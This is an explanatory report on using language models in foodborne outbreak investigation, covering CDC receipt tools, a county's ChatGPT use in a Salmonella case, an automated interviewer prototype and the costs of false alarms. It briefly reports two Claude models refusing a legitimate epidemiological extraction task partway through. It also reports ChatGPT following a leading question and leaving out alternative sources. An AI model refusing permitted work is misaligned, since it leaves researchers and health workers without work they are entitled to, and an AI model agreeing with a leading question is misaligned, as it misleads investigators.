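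They illustrate it with an invented outbreak that spreads from poultry to people. One agent detects social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry in the same province, and finds an unidentified virus in the local wastewater data. A second agent checks immunity and hospital capacity, runs a simulation and estimates that each patient could soon infect more than 2.5 others. A third drafts an alert for health officials and a plainer one for community health workers, and holds both until a person checks them. The fourth suggests closing live poultry markets in the district, moving antiviral drugs from a neighbouring province and screening travellers for fever.

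The article is a viewpoint and does not test the framework. It cites five earlier studies as evidence that such coordinated systems work faster than traditional ones. As the article describes them, one is a theoretical framework, and the others deal with combining data sources, analysing social media, monitoring wastewater and detecting unusual patterns in data. One found that social media posts ran about a week ahead of official figures. These studies support parts of the framework, but none shows that a chain of agents can turn a rumour into a sensible recommendation. Errors could also build up from one agent to the next. If the first agent misreads the posts, the simulation will produce a precise estimate for an outbreak that does not exist.

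Yang and colleagues acknowledge many of the dangers. Too many weak alerts could lead staff to ignore a real one. Agents could pick up text that other agents wrote and mistake it for independent confirmation. Officials might accept recommendations without question and, over time, lose the skill to interpret raw data themselves. Yang and colleagues therefore call for human review as a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on a recommendation, and for regular exercises in which staff work without the software.

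It also recommends "shadow testing", which can provide evidence that most of this research lacks. A new system runs alongside the existing one on live data but sends no alerts, and the agency can later compare what each system flagged and when. The model cannot have seen the outcomes in training, because they are still unknown when the system makes its judgements, and a false alarm wastes only the time needed to check it.

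## What have language models contributed to actual outbreak investigations?

So far, investigators have mainly used language models for paperwork. Since February 2024, CDC has had AI tools that read patients' shopping receipts and summarise the foods on them, but there seem to be no public figures on their accuracy or the time they save. A county health department in Illinois reported that ChatGPT helped it identify the ice in a beer cooler as the likely source of a *Salmonella* outbreak. Staff apparently suspected the ice before they consulted ChatGPT, so it probably added little. Researchers have also begun to test models as interviewers, but with simulated patients and role-playing volunteers.

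### Reading receipts in SEDRIC

Patients who can't remember what they bought last month may still have a record of it. *Assessment of recall error in self-reported food consumption histories among adults*, a German study, found that food histories became less complete the longer investigators waited to ask for them. The researchers suggest using electronic payment data where they exist. *Leveraging Food Purchase History to Solve Foodborne Outbreaks*, a guide from the Association of Food and Drug Officials, describes a 2021 outbreak of *Salmonella* infections linked to Italian-style meats. Patients gave officials the last four digits of their credit cards, and the officials worked with a retailer to look up the purchases, which confirmed the specific product.

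Going through such records by hand is slow. CDC's tools for speeding it up are part of the System for Enteric Disease Response, Investigation, and Coordination (SEDRIC), a web platform for multistate outbreaks that CDC built with the software company Palantir. According to CDC's *SEDRIC*, the platform combines patient, laboratory and traceback data and has more than 450 users, including some in every state. Investigators use it to keep a line list, a table with one row for each patient and columns for details such as age, test results and foods eaten.

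Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, has published short descriptions of two AI tools for investigating foodborne outbreaks. *DCIPHER (SEDRIC) AIP for Advanced Foodborne Outbreak Investigation (Receipt Reading)* covers a tool that turns receipts, shopper-card records and free-text answers into structured data, which staff can check and correct. *DCIPHER (SEDRIC) AIP for Advanced Foodborne Outbreak Investigation (AI Summarization)* covers a companion tool that groups different names for the same food, such as coriander and cilantro, including names in other languages, and produces a summary for the investigators. HHS does not name the underlying model, but AIP is Palantir's product for connecting language models to an organisation's data.

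In a hypothetical outbreak with ten patients, a search of their records for "cilantro" finds it for three. A fourth patient's receipt lists "CORIANDER LEAF", a fifth patient wrote "fresh dhania", using the Hindi name, and a sixth patient's shopper-card record includes pico de gallo, a salsa that normally contains cilantro. Matching all these names raises the count to six. A seventh patient bought "GRND CORIANDER", but the tool should keep that separate because it is the dried seed, which has a different supply chain.

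The count matters because investigators compare it with what healthy people eat. SEDRIC includes a calculator for this, based on a 2006–2007 survey of the areas that FoodNet covers. Investigators made the same comparison for two *E. coli* outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, as described in *Two multistate outbreaks of a reoccurring Shiga toxin-producing Escherichia coli strain*, which they linked to romaine lettuce. If a proportion *p* of healthy people eat a food, the probability that at least *k* of *n* patients would have eaten it by chance is

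*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* patients out of *n*. Suppose 20% of healthy people eat fresh coriander in a typical week.

| How the tool matches names | Patients counted | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Cilantro" only | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| All names for the fresh herb | 6 of 10 | 0.6% |
| Ground spice included by mistake | 7 of 10 | 0.1% |

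A missed synonym can therefore hide the contaminated food, and a wrong match can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Even with perfect matching, investigators who check hundreds of foods will find a few low probabilities by chance. Among 300 foods unrelated to the outbreak, about two would have probabilities below 0.6%. Receipts also record what a household bought, while the survey, conducted nearly twenty years ago, recorded what individuals ate.

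Development of both tools began in October 2023, and CDC started using them in February 2024. HHS expects them to save epidemiologists time and perhaps lead investigators to use receipts more often. It says the documentation of the training and evaluation data is partly complete, and it gives no error rate for reading receipts or matching names. There is also no public count of outbreaks in which the summaries changed what investigators did. Staff review should catch some misread lines, but a wrong match could be harder to notice if staff see only the totals.

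### Suggesting which food to suspect

CDC also has a tool that goes beyond organising records and suggests possible sources. HHS's *DFWED Food Vehicle Investigation Module* describes software that CDC developed in-house and has used since May 2023. It does three things with the line list:

- It estimates the probability that each food is associated with the outbreak.
- It looks for past outbreaks with similar patients and timing.
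- It sorts the foods that patients reported into broad categories and compares them with the FoodNet survey, adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity.

HHS refers to "language learning models" and text classification, so it is unclear whether the software uses a language model in the modern sense. HHS also lists the documentation of the evaluation data as missing or unavailable.

Older statistical work suggests that predicting the food responsible from an outbreak's features is difficult. *Epidemiological Data Mining for Assisting with Foodborne Outbreak Investigation* tested a model that classified outbreaks as beef, dairy or vegetable using the number of cases, the percentage of patients who were female, the setting and whether several states had cases. The model did well on beef but poorly on the others, especially dairy, possibly because it had uneven numbers of examples. Any tool that learns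 from past outbreaks will also tend to suggest foods that have caused outbreaks before, and would be less likely to suggest an unusual source such as tara flour or the ice in a beer cooler.

### The beer cooler in Brown County

The best-documented use of a chatbot in a real foodborne investigation was in rural Illinois. Houser (2026) describes it in *Multicounty Outbreak of Salmonella Agbeni Linked to Ice in a Cooler*, published in CDC's weekly report. Houser works for the Brown County Health Department, which led the investigation.

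The county fair ran from 30 July to 4 August 2024. The next day, the sheriff told the health department that many potential jurors for an upcoming trial had recently had a stomach illness. Confidentiality rules prevented the sheriff from giving names, and the department did not open an investigation until a week later, when the state reported a laboratory-confirmed infection with *Salmonella* Agbeni.

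Investigators eventually counted 13 cases in five counties, of which laboratories had confirmed seven. The other six patients were close contacts of the confirmed ones, had milder symptoms and were not tested. The 13 patients were aged 23 to 53, and ten were men.

Staff first suspected the food stalls or the portable toilets. They interviewed all 13 patients with the state's foodborne illness questionnaire and found that four had eaten nothing at the fair, while the others had bought food from six different vendors on different days. Four had never used the portable toilets. But all 13 had spent time in the infield, an area in front of the grandstand, and had drunk canned beer from its only beer tent.

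The tent's cooler was a ten-foot length of plastic farm drainage pipe, made of material not intended for contact with food. Workers had rinsed it with a hose once, at the start of the week, and never washed it with soap. They handled the ice and cans barehanded and had nowhere in the tent to wash their hands. The cooler did not drain fully, so cans sat in old meltwater as workers added new ice each day. Two of the workers later tested positive for *Salmonella*, though they had also drunk the beer. One patient remembered seeing leftover food in the cooler overnight. Fair officials said the rules did not allow this, and nobody could verify the report.

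All the fair's vendors had access to ice that the same company made with town water, so the department thought the ice was more likely to have been contaminated in the tent than at the supplier. It could not test this because the ice, the water and the cooler were no longer available when the investigation began.

### Six questions for ChatGPT

On 21 August, staff entered information about the patients into ChatGPT, including the day they fell ill, what they ate and drank, which vendors they used and whether they had been in the infield or the grandstand. Staff then asked six questions, paraphrased here with the answers Houser reports.

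| Question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Will *S.* Agbeni grow in a badly drained cooler? | It could, given standing meltwater, hot days and poor sanitation. |
| Is any source other than ice likely if the location had only canned drinks and no food? | Contaminated meltwater on the cans, followed by transfer from hand to mouth, is a plausible route. |
| How likely is contaminated ice compared with another exposure? | Ice is the explanation most consistent with the conditions described and the lack of a common food. |
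| Why would some people fall ill and others stay well? | They may have had different doses or handled the cans differently, and the water temperature may have varied. |
| What similar outbreaks are in the scientific literature? | Studies have linked contaminated ice, or drinks stored in ice, to intestinal illness. |
| What is the probability of a *Salmonella* outbreak linked to contaminated ice? | It gave no number, but described such outbreaks as well documented and ice as a credible source that investigators often overlook. |

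The opening question assumed that the cooler was the problem. Only one question asked for alternatives, and the answer, as Houser summarises it, returned to the meltwater. It omitted another obvious possibility, that an infected worker had contaminated the cans directly. A more useful prompt would have listed the patients' exposures without mentioning ice, then asked for several possible sources and the evidence that would distinguish them.

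Houser writes that the department used ChatGPT to look for other possible sources and that no other common exposure emerged, which the interviews had already shown.

ChatGPT's answer that similar outbreaks are well documented also looks weakly supported. Houser attaches three references to it. Judging by their titles, only one is about an outbreak linked to ice, and its cause was norovirus. The others are a review of the hygiene of food ice and a national estimate of foodborne illness. Houser also notes that ice rarely transmits *Salmonella*, which fits poorly with ChatGPT's answer.

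### The missing comparison

The strongest evidence for the cooler is that all 13 patients drank the beer. Its strength depends on how many healthy people also drank it, and Houser reports no comparison group. If half the healthy adults in the infield had drunk beer from the tent, the chance that 13 unrelated patients would all have done so is about 1 in 8,000, but if nine in ten had, it is about 1 in 4.

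The patients were also connected, because investigators found the six probable cases among people close to the confirmed patients. Friends and spouses tend to drink together, and some may have caught the infection from each other. For the seven confirmed patients alone, the same calculations give about 1 in 128 and nearly 1 in 2.

Houser adds that the department found no illness among people who had not visited the beer tent. This is useful evidence, but staff looked for cases by contacting fair officials and people they knew and by checking social media. Houser does not say how many people they asked. The FoodNet survey doesn't cover how many people drink beer at a fair in Illinois, and ChatGPT could not have supplied that figure either. The department would have had to ask a few dozen healthy infield visitors what they drank, which ChatGPT could have suggested.

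The cooler is still a plausible source, given how dirty it was and the lack of any shared food. Houser accepts that the department could not definitively identify it as the source without samples.

### Did ChatGPT help?

Houser gives two contradictory accounts of what ChatGPT contributed. In the discussion, Houser writes that using AI to generate hypotheses "helped identify contaminated ice as the most likely source" and that AI was effective for "early case finding". In the limitations section, Houser writes that the department used ChatGPT only to summarise published research in support of a hypothesis its environmental health team had developed independently, and not to find cases or assess exposures.

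The limitations section fits the order of events better, because staff consulted ChatGPT on the last day of their search for further cases and began by asking about the cooler. But the section doesn't explain why they entered details about individual patients, or why they asked ChatGPT to weigh ice against other exposures, which looks a lot like exposure assessment. Most likely, ChatGPT gathered background information and made staff more confident in a suspicion they already had. Some readers may see only the stronger claim about early case finding. The Rural Health Information Hub, which catalogues research for rural health workers, repeats it in its summary.

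Houser argues that using ChatGPT made sense because formal case reports were slow or limited and AI gave a rural department a quick overview. The argument has some merit, since a small department may have nobody who has investigated an outbreak linked to ice. Houser also reports that staff checked all of ChatGPT's summaries against the original research before using them, and that the department based its conclusions on interviews, laboratory results and what it learned about the cooler.

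Beth Mole was more sceptical in Ars Technica's *In puzzling outbreak, officials look to cold beer, gross ice, and ChatGPT* (2026), writing that it remained unclear whether the chatbot had helped. According to the article's subheading, ChatGPT "convinced health investigators they had the right answer". Houser's account is consistent with that claim but doesn't show it to be true. InsideHook's *What Did AI and Beer Have to Do With a Salmonella Outbreak?* took up Mole's question of why the investigators needed AI at all. It also pointed out that information about *Salmonella* and ice was already public, and that a chatbot could mislead an investigation by inventing information.

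The department's checks against the literature reduce the risk of invented facts. They are much less effective against the model agreeing with a leading question, because each statement can be accurate even when the answer omits the alternatives. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether fluent explanations make experts overconfident, but in other settings.

A mistake would have done little harm in this case. The department now requires organisers to sanitise ice coolers with bleach and has made cooler hygiene a condition of vendor licences. Both measures would be sensible even if the *Salmonella* had come from somewhere else. Evidence of the same quality would be much more troubling if investigators suspected a company's product on sale in 30 states.

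### Patients' details in a commercial chatbot

Houser does not report whether staff removed names before entering the data or what kind of ChatGPT account they used. The type of account matters because, in 2024, OpenAI could train its models on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out, while business accounts were exempt by default.

Removing names might not have been enough to protect patients' identities. The fair's host community has about 4,200 people, and Houser calls it close-knit. Someone who knew when a patient fell ill, which stalls they ate at and that they had been in the beer tent could perhaps work out who they were. Some patients were already reluctant to talk because they did not want to implicate neighbours, and they might have said less if they had expected their answers to go to a technology company.

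HHS's *ChatCDC* describes an internal chatbot that lets CDC employees summarise documents without uploading data to outside tools. HHS also gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. County health workers are not HHS employees, so they may not be able to use these tools. They could run an open model on their own computers if they have the equipment and someone to maintain it.

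Brown County had a simpler solution because five of the six questions needed no patient data. The other, which compared ice with other exposures, needed only totals, such as how many patients drank beer (all 13) and how many ate nothing (four).

Official tools also raise privacy questions. HHS states that the food vehicle module involves personally identifiable information held by the agency, but that the receipt tools do not. It lists the privacy assessments for all three as ongoing, although the tools are already in use.

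### Where investigators run short of time

The Michigan *Cyclospora* outbreak of summer 2026 gives a better idea of where automation might help. Hasan, Leahy and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclosporiasis Outbreak in Michigan, May–July 2026*, report that the state had 6,065 cases by 22 July and had interviewed 3,114 (51%) of the patients. By late August, Michigan had 14,492 cases.

Interviewing patients is laborious. KFF Health News' *Nurses Chase Cyclospora, Aided by Interviews, Fast-Food Receipts* describes nurses in one county who had hundreds of calls to make and tried to keep each under an hour. They asked patients to find restaurant receipts, scroll through purchases in grocery apps and remember whether a taco was crunchy or soft. One nurse, who normally works in an immunisation clinic, had not been back there for months.

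Investigators also had to work out what was in each meal. Of the patients interviewed, 2,168 had eaten at one restaurant chain. Investigators extracted the ingredients for an early subset of 190 patients and found that 170 (89.5%) had eaten a menu item containing iceberg lettuce.

A language model could probably have coded the other 1,978 meals quickly, but it isn't clear that this would have changed much. If the 190 were typical, the true share was between about 84% and 93%. That is precise enough to make lettuce a suspect, and the state had already warned the public about lettuce on 13 July. A restaurant chain also uses standard recipes, so investigators could code most meals from a table of its menu items. The model would be more useful for matching a patient's vague description to the right item, and for independent restaurants that have no such table.

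The 2,951 patients who were not interviewed are the bigger gap. Some may have refused or not answered the phone, but others might have talked to an automated interviewer if one had been available.

### An automated interviewer

Such interviewers now exist, at least as prototypes. Asnani, Fazliani and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Epira*, describe one that works by text or voice. A language model conducts the conversation, and a separate program with fixed rules controls it. After each answer from the patient, the interview goes through the following steps:

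1. The language model proposes its next question, any new entries for the case record and any safety warnings.
2. The controller accepts only entries that belong to the current stage of the interview, such as symptoms or recent activities.
3. It moves to the next stage only when the required entries are complete, though it skips a question that the model has repeated without getting anywhere.
4. It stops the interview and refers the patient to staff if the patient reports emergency symptoms or asks for a person.

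Administrators can add a disease to Epira by supplying a questionnaire or by having Epira draft one from the websites of public health bodies. The draft gives a source for every question, and a qualified reviewer must approve it. A version for *Cyclospora* already asks about food, water and travel, but Asnani and colleagues tested Epira only on measles and gonorrhoea, where the aim is to find people the patient may have infected.

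They wrote 108 fictional patients, each with a hidden list of correct answers and contacts, and had another language model play them. Each patient was interviewed for both diseases, with two models, and with and without the controller, making 864 interviews. The table gives the results for the 72 harder patients, some of whom were reluctant to share information.

| Disease and model | Required answers, Epira | Required answers, open-ended chatbot | Contacts found, Epira | Contacts found, open-ended chatbot |
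|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, Qwen2.5 | 85.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| Measles, GPT-5.4 | 95.3% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 61.9% |
| Gonorrhoea, Qwen2.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 61.7% | 65.6% |
| Gonorrhoea, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 63.3% |

Epira collected far more of the required answers than the same language models did when used as open-ended chatbots. The comparison somewhat overstates Epira's advantage, because the chatbots had only minimal instructions. Testing the chatbots with the full questionnaire but no controller would have shown how much Epira's fixed rules contributed.

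Epira was not clearly better at finding contacts. Among these harder patients, the improvement was statistically significant only for gonorrhoea with GPT-5.4, and every version missed at least a quarter of the contacts. Epira may also miss information when taking food histories. It would probably complete the many fixed questions in a foodborne illness questionnaire, but investigators also need patients to volunteer meals and snacks that no question mentions.

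In a second study, 72 paid volunteers each played a fictional patient. All of them finished the interview, and they rated its usability at 83 out of 100 on average. Most preferred it to a long online form, and on average they did not want a human interviewer instead. They were less comfortable about privacy, especially in the gonorrhoea interviews. Many also found the measles interview too long; it took the simulated patients 35 to 40 exchanges.

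These evaluations did not test memory, because the simulated patients and the volunteers had their answers in front of them, whereas a real patient may have to recall two weeks of meals. Asnani and colleagues also did not compare Epira with a human interviewer, who might get more information from a hesitant patient. Epira's main advantage for foodborne illness could be speed, since it could contact people on the day a laboratory reports their infection, while they remember more. It is also cheap, at about 40 cents for a measles interview with GPT-5.4 and no fee per interview with Qwen2.5, which ran locally.

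### Coding foods and generating hypotheses

After an interview, someone has to enter the answers in a line list. Cal Poly DxHub's *Transforming public health surveillance* describes a prototype for a similar task, extracting data from the electronic case reports that hospitals send to health departments. The prototype splits each report into sections, sorts the sections into categories such as laboratory results and travel history, and uses a language model to extract details from the free text.

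The nearest evidence on coding foods comes from nutrition research. *AI-Assisted Ultra-Processed Food Identification* (Chuang and Huang, 2026) compared how three models and 32 people, a mix of dietitians, nutrition students and members of the public, classified Taiwanese foods by how heavily processed they were. On 30 common dishes, the models averaged 82.2% and the people 55.2%. On 133 ingredients, the gap was much smaller (71.2% to 66.6%) and could have been due to chance. In *Large Language Models for Real-World Nutrition Assessment*, three models sorted 1,992 foods into healthy and unhealthy, and each agreed with a human expert on 90% or 91% of them.

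These results suggest that models can identify much of what is in a dish, but outbreak investigators need finer distinctions. They may have to tell iceberg from romaine lettuce, or one brand of salad mix from another, and a model that got every health category right could still confuse these products.

Evidence on hypothesis generation is even more indirect. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, researchers gave a model artificial letters about cancer patients and asked it to propose associations. With 80 letters, the data fully supported the model's reasons for all five of its hypotheses. With 160 letters, most of its reasons were only partly correct or wrong, but evaluators still found the hypotheses fairly plausible. The test was small, but it suggests that a model could become less reliable as an outbreak's line list grows, when staff would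 also find its errors hardest to spot. Using ordinary software to count the exposures, and the model only to interpret the totals, would avoid part of this problem.

Summarising research, the task Houser emphasises, has been tested more thoroughly. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared the facts that five models extracted from papers on dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola and Lassa, with those extracted by experts. The models were fairly good at recognising when a paper contained relevant data, with average F1 scores of 72% to 80%. They were worse at recording the details correctly, and none averaged more than 67%. GPT-5.2 reached 84% on details of past outbreaks, though only for Lassa and Zika. The researchers concluded that the models were not reliable enough to use unsupervised.

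This is a harder task than giving a general answer about ice, and current models are probably better at it. The researchers could not evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 because both refused the task partway through, and newer models may do the same. A health department that relied on one model could face the same refusal during an outbreak, when it has little time to set up another.

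## What do false alarms cost, and how many should be tolerated?

How many false alarms an agency should tolerate depends on what it does about each one. A health department can reasonably make dozens of fruitless phone calls for every outbreak it finds. Publicly naming the wrong food is far more expensive. A mistaken warning in 2008 cost Florida's tomato industry an estimated $100 million or more. But waiting for certainty also does harm, because people keep eating the contaminated food. None of the large false alarms described here came from AI, but a language model that reads millions of reviews could produce many small ones.

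### Why most flags are wrong when true reports are rare

Mistral-Large, the best prompted model at recognising illness in restaurant reviews, had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 92.6%. The share of its flags that would be correct also depends on the base rate, *b*:

precision = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

The top line is the share of all reviews that the model flags correctly, and the bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly. For 10,000 reviews, the formula gives these results:

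| Base rate | True reports | True reports flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.7% (the keyword-filtered test reviews) | 3,770 | 3,578 | 464 | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 737 | 11% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 28 | 742 | 4% |

The model performs equally well in all three rows. In the last row, it still flags nearly every true report, but someone has to read about 27 flags to find each one.

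The two lower rows are probably too pessimistic, because specificity should be higher on ordinary reviews than on the keyword-filtered test set, which Laurence and colleagues call "adversarial". But at a base rate of 0.3%, specificity would need to be much higher, at 99.7%, for even half of the model's flags to be correct.

The keyword filter prevents most false flags. In the British study, it cut about a million reviews to 11,500, of which roughly 4,300 reported illness. If the model made errors at the same rate on all text, it would produce about 74,000 false flags on the full million reviews and about 540 on the filtered ones. Either way, it would find about 4,100 of those 4,300 reports.

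The filter's drawback is that it discards any report containing none of its words. Nobody knows how many true reports it discards, because the annotators only labelled reviews that had passed it. Suppose it discards one in five. Without the filter, the model would find about 1,000 more true reports. For each of these, it would also raise about 72 false flags if its specificity on the discarded reviews were 92.6%, or about one if it were 99.9%. An agency would need to know that specificity before dropping the filter, but there seems to be no published figure. Measuring how many true reports the filter discards would also be tedious, because even if it discards one in five, only about one discarded review in a thousand would be a true report.

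Even a correct flag only identifies a report of illness, and most illnesses are not part of a detectable outbreak. In New York's Yelp pilot, 0.3% of the flagged reviews led staff to an outbreak. Staff interviewed 27 of the reviewers, and 11% of those interviews led to an outbreak. If every reviewer they contacted had given an interview, and the same percentage had led to an outbreak, the share of all flagged reviews would have been about 1.6%.

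### When acting is worth the risk

Whether 0.3% or 11% is high enough to act on depends on how the cost of a mistake compares with the gain from being right. Let *p* be the probability that the outbreak is real, *C* the cost of acting when it is not, and *B* the net benefit of acting when it is. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worthwhile when

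*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

At this threshold, the agency would accept *B*/*C* false alarms for each real outbreak. The table applies the rule to four actions, using invented dollar figures.

| Action | *C*, cost if wrong | *B*, net benefit if right | Act if *p* is above | False alarms accepted per real outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone interview | $50 | $5,000 | 1% | 100 |
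| Restaurant inspection | $500 | $10,000 | 5% | 20 |
| Recall of one company's product | $5 million | $15 million | 25% | 3 |
| Public warning about a whole crop | $100 million | $50 million | 67% | 0.5 |

With these numbers, phoning every reviewer New York's software flagged would have been borderline, because the chance of finding an outbreak was between 0.3% and 1.6%. Phoning only the reviewers who met the department's criteria was clearly worthwhile, because the chance was about 11%. This second conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented figures, since even if a successful call were worth only $500, the threshold would be 9%, still below 11%.

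The recall has a lower threshold than the warning because it can be limited to one company's product, or even to particular lots. A warning about tomatoes hurts every tomato grower in the country, including the ones whose tomatoes are fine. A narrower action does less harm when it is wrong, so an agency can take it on weaker evidence.

The probability used to decide on an action has to match that action. For a phone call or an inspection, it is the chance that there is an outbreak at all. For a warning or a recall, it is the chance that the named food is the source, which can be low even when nobody doubts the outbreak. In both 2008 and 2011, officials correctly concluded that there was an outbreak but blamed the wrong food.

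An agency can usually wait for more evidence, and *B* is then the gain from acting before that evidence arrives. If a laboratory result is due tomorrow, *B* includes only the illnesses prevented by acting a day earlier, and it shrinks further as an outbreak fades. *C* should include any illnesses that the true source causes while investigators and the public are focused on the wrong one.

Applying the rule takes political judgment as well as arithmetic, because growers bear most of the cost of a mistaken warning while diners get most of the benefit of a correct one. Adding the two together assumes an agreed price at which a farmer's losses can be weighed against an illness that someone else avoids.

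### Tomatoes in 2008

In the spring of 2008, *Salmonella* Saintpaul began infecting people across the United States. Investigators in New Mexico and Texas compared what patients and healthy people had eaten. They found a strong association between illness and raw tomatoes, according to CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul Infections Linked to Raw Produce*. On 7 June the FDA advised consumers nationwide to avoid certain types of tomato.

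Nobody ever found a contaminated tomato. Laboratories found the outbreak strain in jalapeño and serrano peppers, according to *Breakdown*, a review of the public record by the Produce Safety Project, an initiative of The Pew Charitable Trusts. This does not prove that no tomatoes were contaminated, but the only evidence against them came from interviews.

One reason for the mistake is that people often eat tomatoes and peppers together. Another is that CDC's questionnaire of 6 June included no questions about peppers. Even software that accurately counted the foods in the answers would have had little chance of finding the real source.

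Two restaurant investigations in Texas, begun in late June, largely resolved the question. Each compared sick customers with healthy ones who had eaten there on the same dates. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* reports that fresh salsa was the only menu item independently linked to illness in either place. The odds ratios were 37 and 13, but both estimates were very imprecise because the studies were small, with 87 people in one and 61 in the other. Raw jalapeños were the only ingredient in both salsas, one of which was made with canned tomatoes.

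Estimates of the damage to growers vary widely. The Produce Safety Project puts it at more than $100 million for Florida and close to $14 million for Georgia. Growing Produce's *Lessons Learned From 2008 Food Safety Scare* puts the cost to tomato growers at $150 million, while Farm Progress reports that the president of a Californian growers' group put it at up to $300 million for California alone. Trade groups have an interest in high figures, and nobody seems to have audited these. Even the lowest estimate suggests that growers lost well over $100 million.

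The loss was probably larger than the warning required, because the FDA had advised against only some types of tomatoes but many people stopped buying tomatoes altogether. The Produce Safety Project suggests that confused communication contributed. Five state and federal agencies had announced the outbreak over four days, and the facts they gave differed significantly.

### Cucumbers in 2011

Germany's *E. coli* outbreak of 2011 was far deadlier. It infected 3,842 people there and killed 53, with another 137 cases and two deaths elsewhere in Europe, according to Food Safety News' *EU Tallies Human & Economic Damages From O104 Outbreak* (2012). The source turned out to be sprouted fenugreek seed from Egypt, but Hamburg's health ministry had first blamed cucumbers from Spain.

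That accusation was based on laboratory evidence. DW's *Cucumber costs* explains that officials issued a warning after initial tests found *E. coli* on some Spanish cucumbers. Scientists later established that it was a different strain from the one making people ill, so the cucumbers had not caused the outbreak.

The European Commission (2011) dated the market crisis to 26 May, when press reports about the cucumbers appeared. Sales of tomatoes, lettuce, sweet peppers and courgettes also fell. In early June, the Centre for Eastern Studies' *German information policy criticised in connection with the EHEC epidemics* (2011) put Spanish farmers' losses at €200 million a week. That rate cannot have lasted long, because Commission staff later estimated losses for the whole EU at €812.6 million, about four weeks of losses at that rate.

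Member states declared damages of €226.2 million. The EU reimbursed €178.2 million, about 22% of the estimated losses. Spain's allocation was the largest, at almost €71 million, according to Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011).

Only part of the €812.6 million can fairly be attributed to the mistake about cucumbers. People were dying and the source was unknown, so many Europeans would have avoided salad whatever Hamburg had announced. No estimate appears to separate the two effects.

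### Whey powder in 2013

There was no outbreak in New Zealand. *The WPC80 Incident* (Government Inquiry into the Whey Protein Concentrate Contamination Incident, 2014) traces the scare to a broken torch. In February 2012, pieces of its lens fell into machinery at a plant owned by Fonterra, the country's dominant dairy company. Staff reprocessed the whey protein powder to remove the pieces, using pipes and hoses they had not cleaned properly.

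Later tests found high levels of a broad group of bacteria in some of the powder. Fonterra then asked AgResearch, a research institute, to test for *Clostridium botulinum*, which causes botulism and can kill. AgResearch was not accredited for that test, and its preliminary report described *C. botulinum* as "likely". When Fonterra alerted the government on 2 August 2013, it overstated how certain the result was and did not hand over the report.

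By then, 37.8 tonnes of powder had gone into thousands of tonnes of products, including infant formula, and the recall covered millions of items. According to the inquiry's earlier *Report on New Zealand's Dairy Food Safety Regulatory System*, two American laboratories confirmed three weeks later that the powder had never been dangerous, because the bacteria were a harmless relative, *C. sporogenes*.

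The French food company Danone, which had used Fonterra's ingredients in baby formula, estimated that the scare cost it €300 million in operating profit. The Citizen's *Fonterra must pay France's Danone $125 mln over botulism scare* reports that arbitrators awarded Danone NZ$183 million. In its annual results, Fonterra (2018) recorded a payment of NZ$232 million relating to the arbitration, and the difference may be interest and legal costs. The payment compensated Danone for part of its loss, so adding these figures would double-count that part. The damage to New Zealand's exports was mostly limited to the suspect products.

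The word "likely" disappeared somewhere between the laboratory and the ministry. A language model that summarises test results could drop a qualifier just as easily. Whoever decides on a recall should therefore see the original report as well as the summary.

The recall may still have been the right decision on the evidence available, even though it turned out to be a false alarm. The inquiry credited the ministry with putting public health first and urging a recall when more definitive results were weeks away, but it also called for more rigorous, science-based decisions. If officials thought contamination was more likely than not, the decision rule would favour a recall as long as *B* was at least as large as *C*, which is a reasonable judgement when a potentially fatal toxin is suspected in baby formula.

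### Illnesses during the wait

The 2008 outbreak also shows how many people can fall ill before a warning. When the FDA warned about tomatoes on 7 June, CDC had reports of 145 infections. The Produce Safety Project points out that more than 800 people were already ill by then, according to CDC's later count by the date symptoms began. They made up 55% of the final total, so even a perfect warning that day would have come too late for most patients.

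About 650 of the confirmed patients fell ill after the warning. Naming peppers that day might have protected some of them, though not those who had already eaten the contaminated food. The number of preventable illnesses could have been higher than 650, because most people with *Salmonella* never have a laboratory test.

Instead, the focus on tomatoes continued for weeks. Officials still called them the lead suspect on 1 July, although the Texas investigations had begun on 20 and 24 June. CDC later wrote that the results of those investigations made jalapeños a likely source. The false alarm about tomatoes helped delay the FDA's warning about raw jalapeños, which came on 9 July. The agency withdrew its tomato advisory on 17 July.

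If the agencies had acted sooner and issued a warning in late May, they would have relied on much the same interviews and probably named the same wrong food. Earlier signals would have helped mainly by letting investigators ask better questions sooner. This is a reason to use language models to prompt inexpensive early steps, such as interviews, rather than early announcements.

The whey powder scare was a false alarm, and it was also raised late. Fonterra approved the botulism test on 21 June 2013 but didn't tell the government or its customers about a potential problem until August. If the bacteria had been *C. botulinum*, babies could have been drinking contaminated formula for those six weeks. If Fonterra had warned its customers in June, they could have quietly stopped using the powder, at much lower cost than a global recall.

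In *The information deficit* (Food Safety News, 2026), Julie Swann argues that catching a contaminated lot two weeks sooner can prevent up to 70% of potential exposures. The article gives no source for the figure, but a simple calculation gives the same number. If people eat a batch of bagged salad at a steady rate over 20 days, a warning that comes 14 days earlier prevents up to 14/20 of the exposures. In practice, people probably eat most of it in the first week or so, so the earlier warning would prevent a smaller share unless it came very early.

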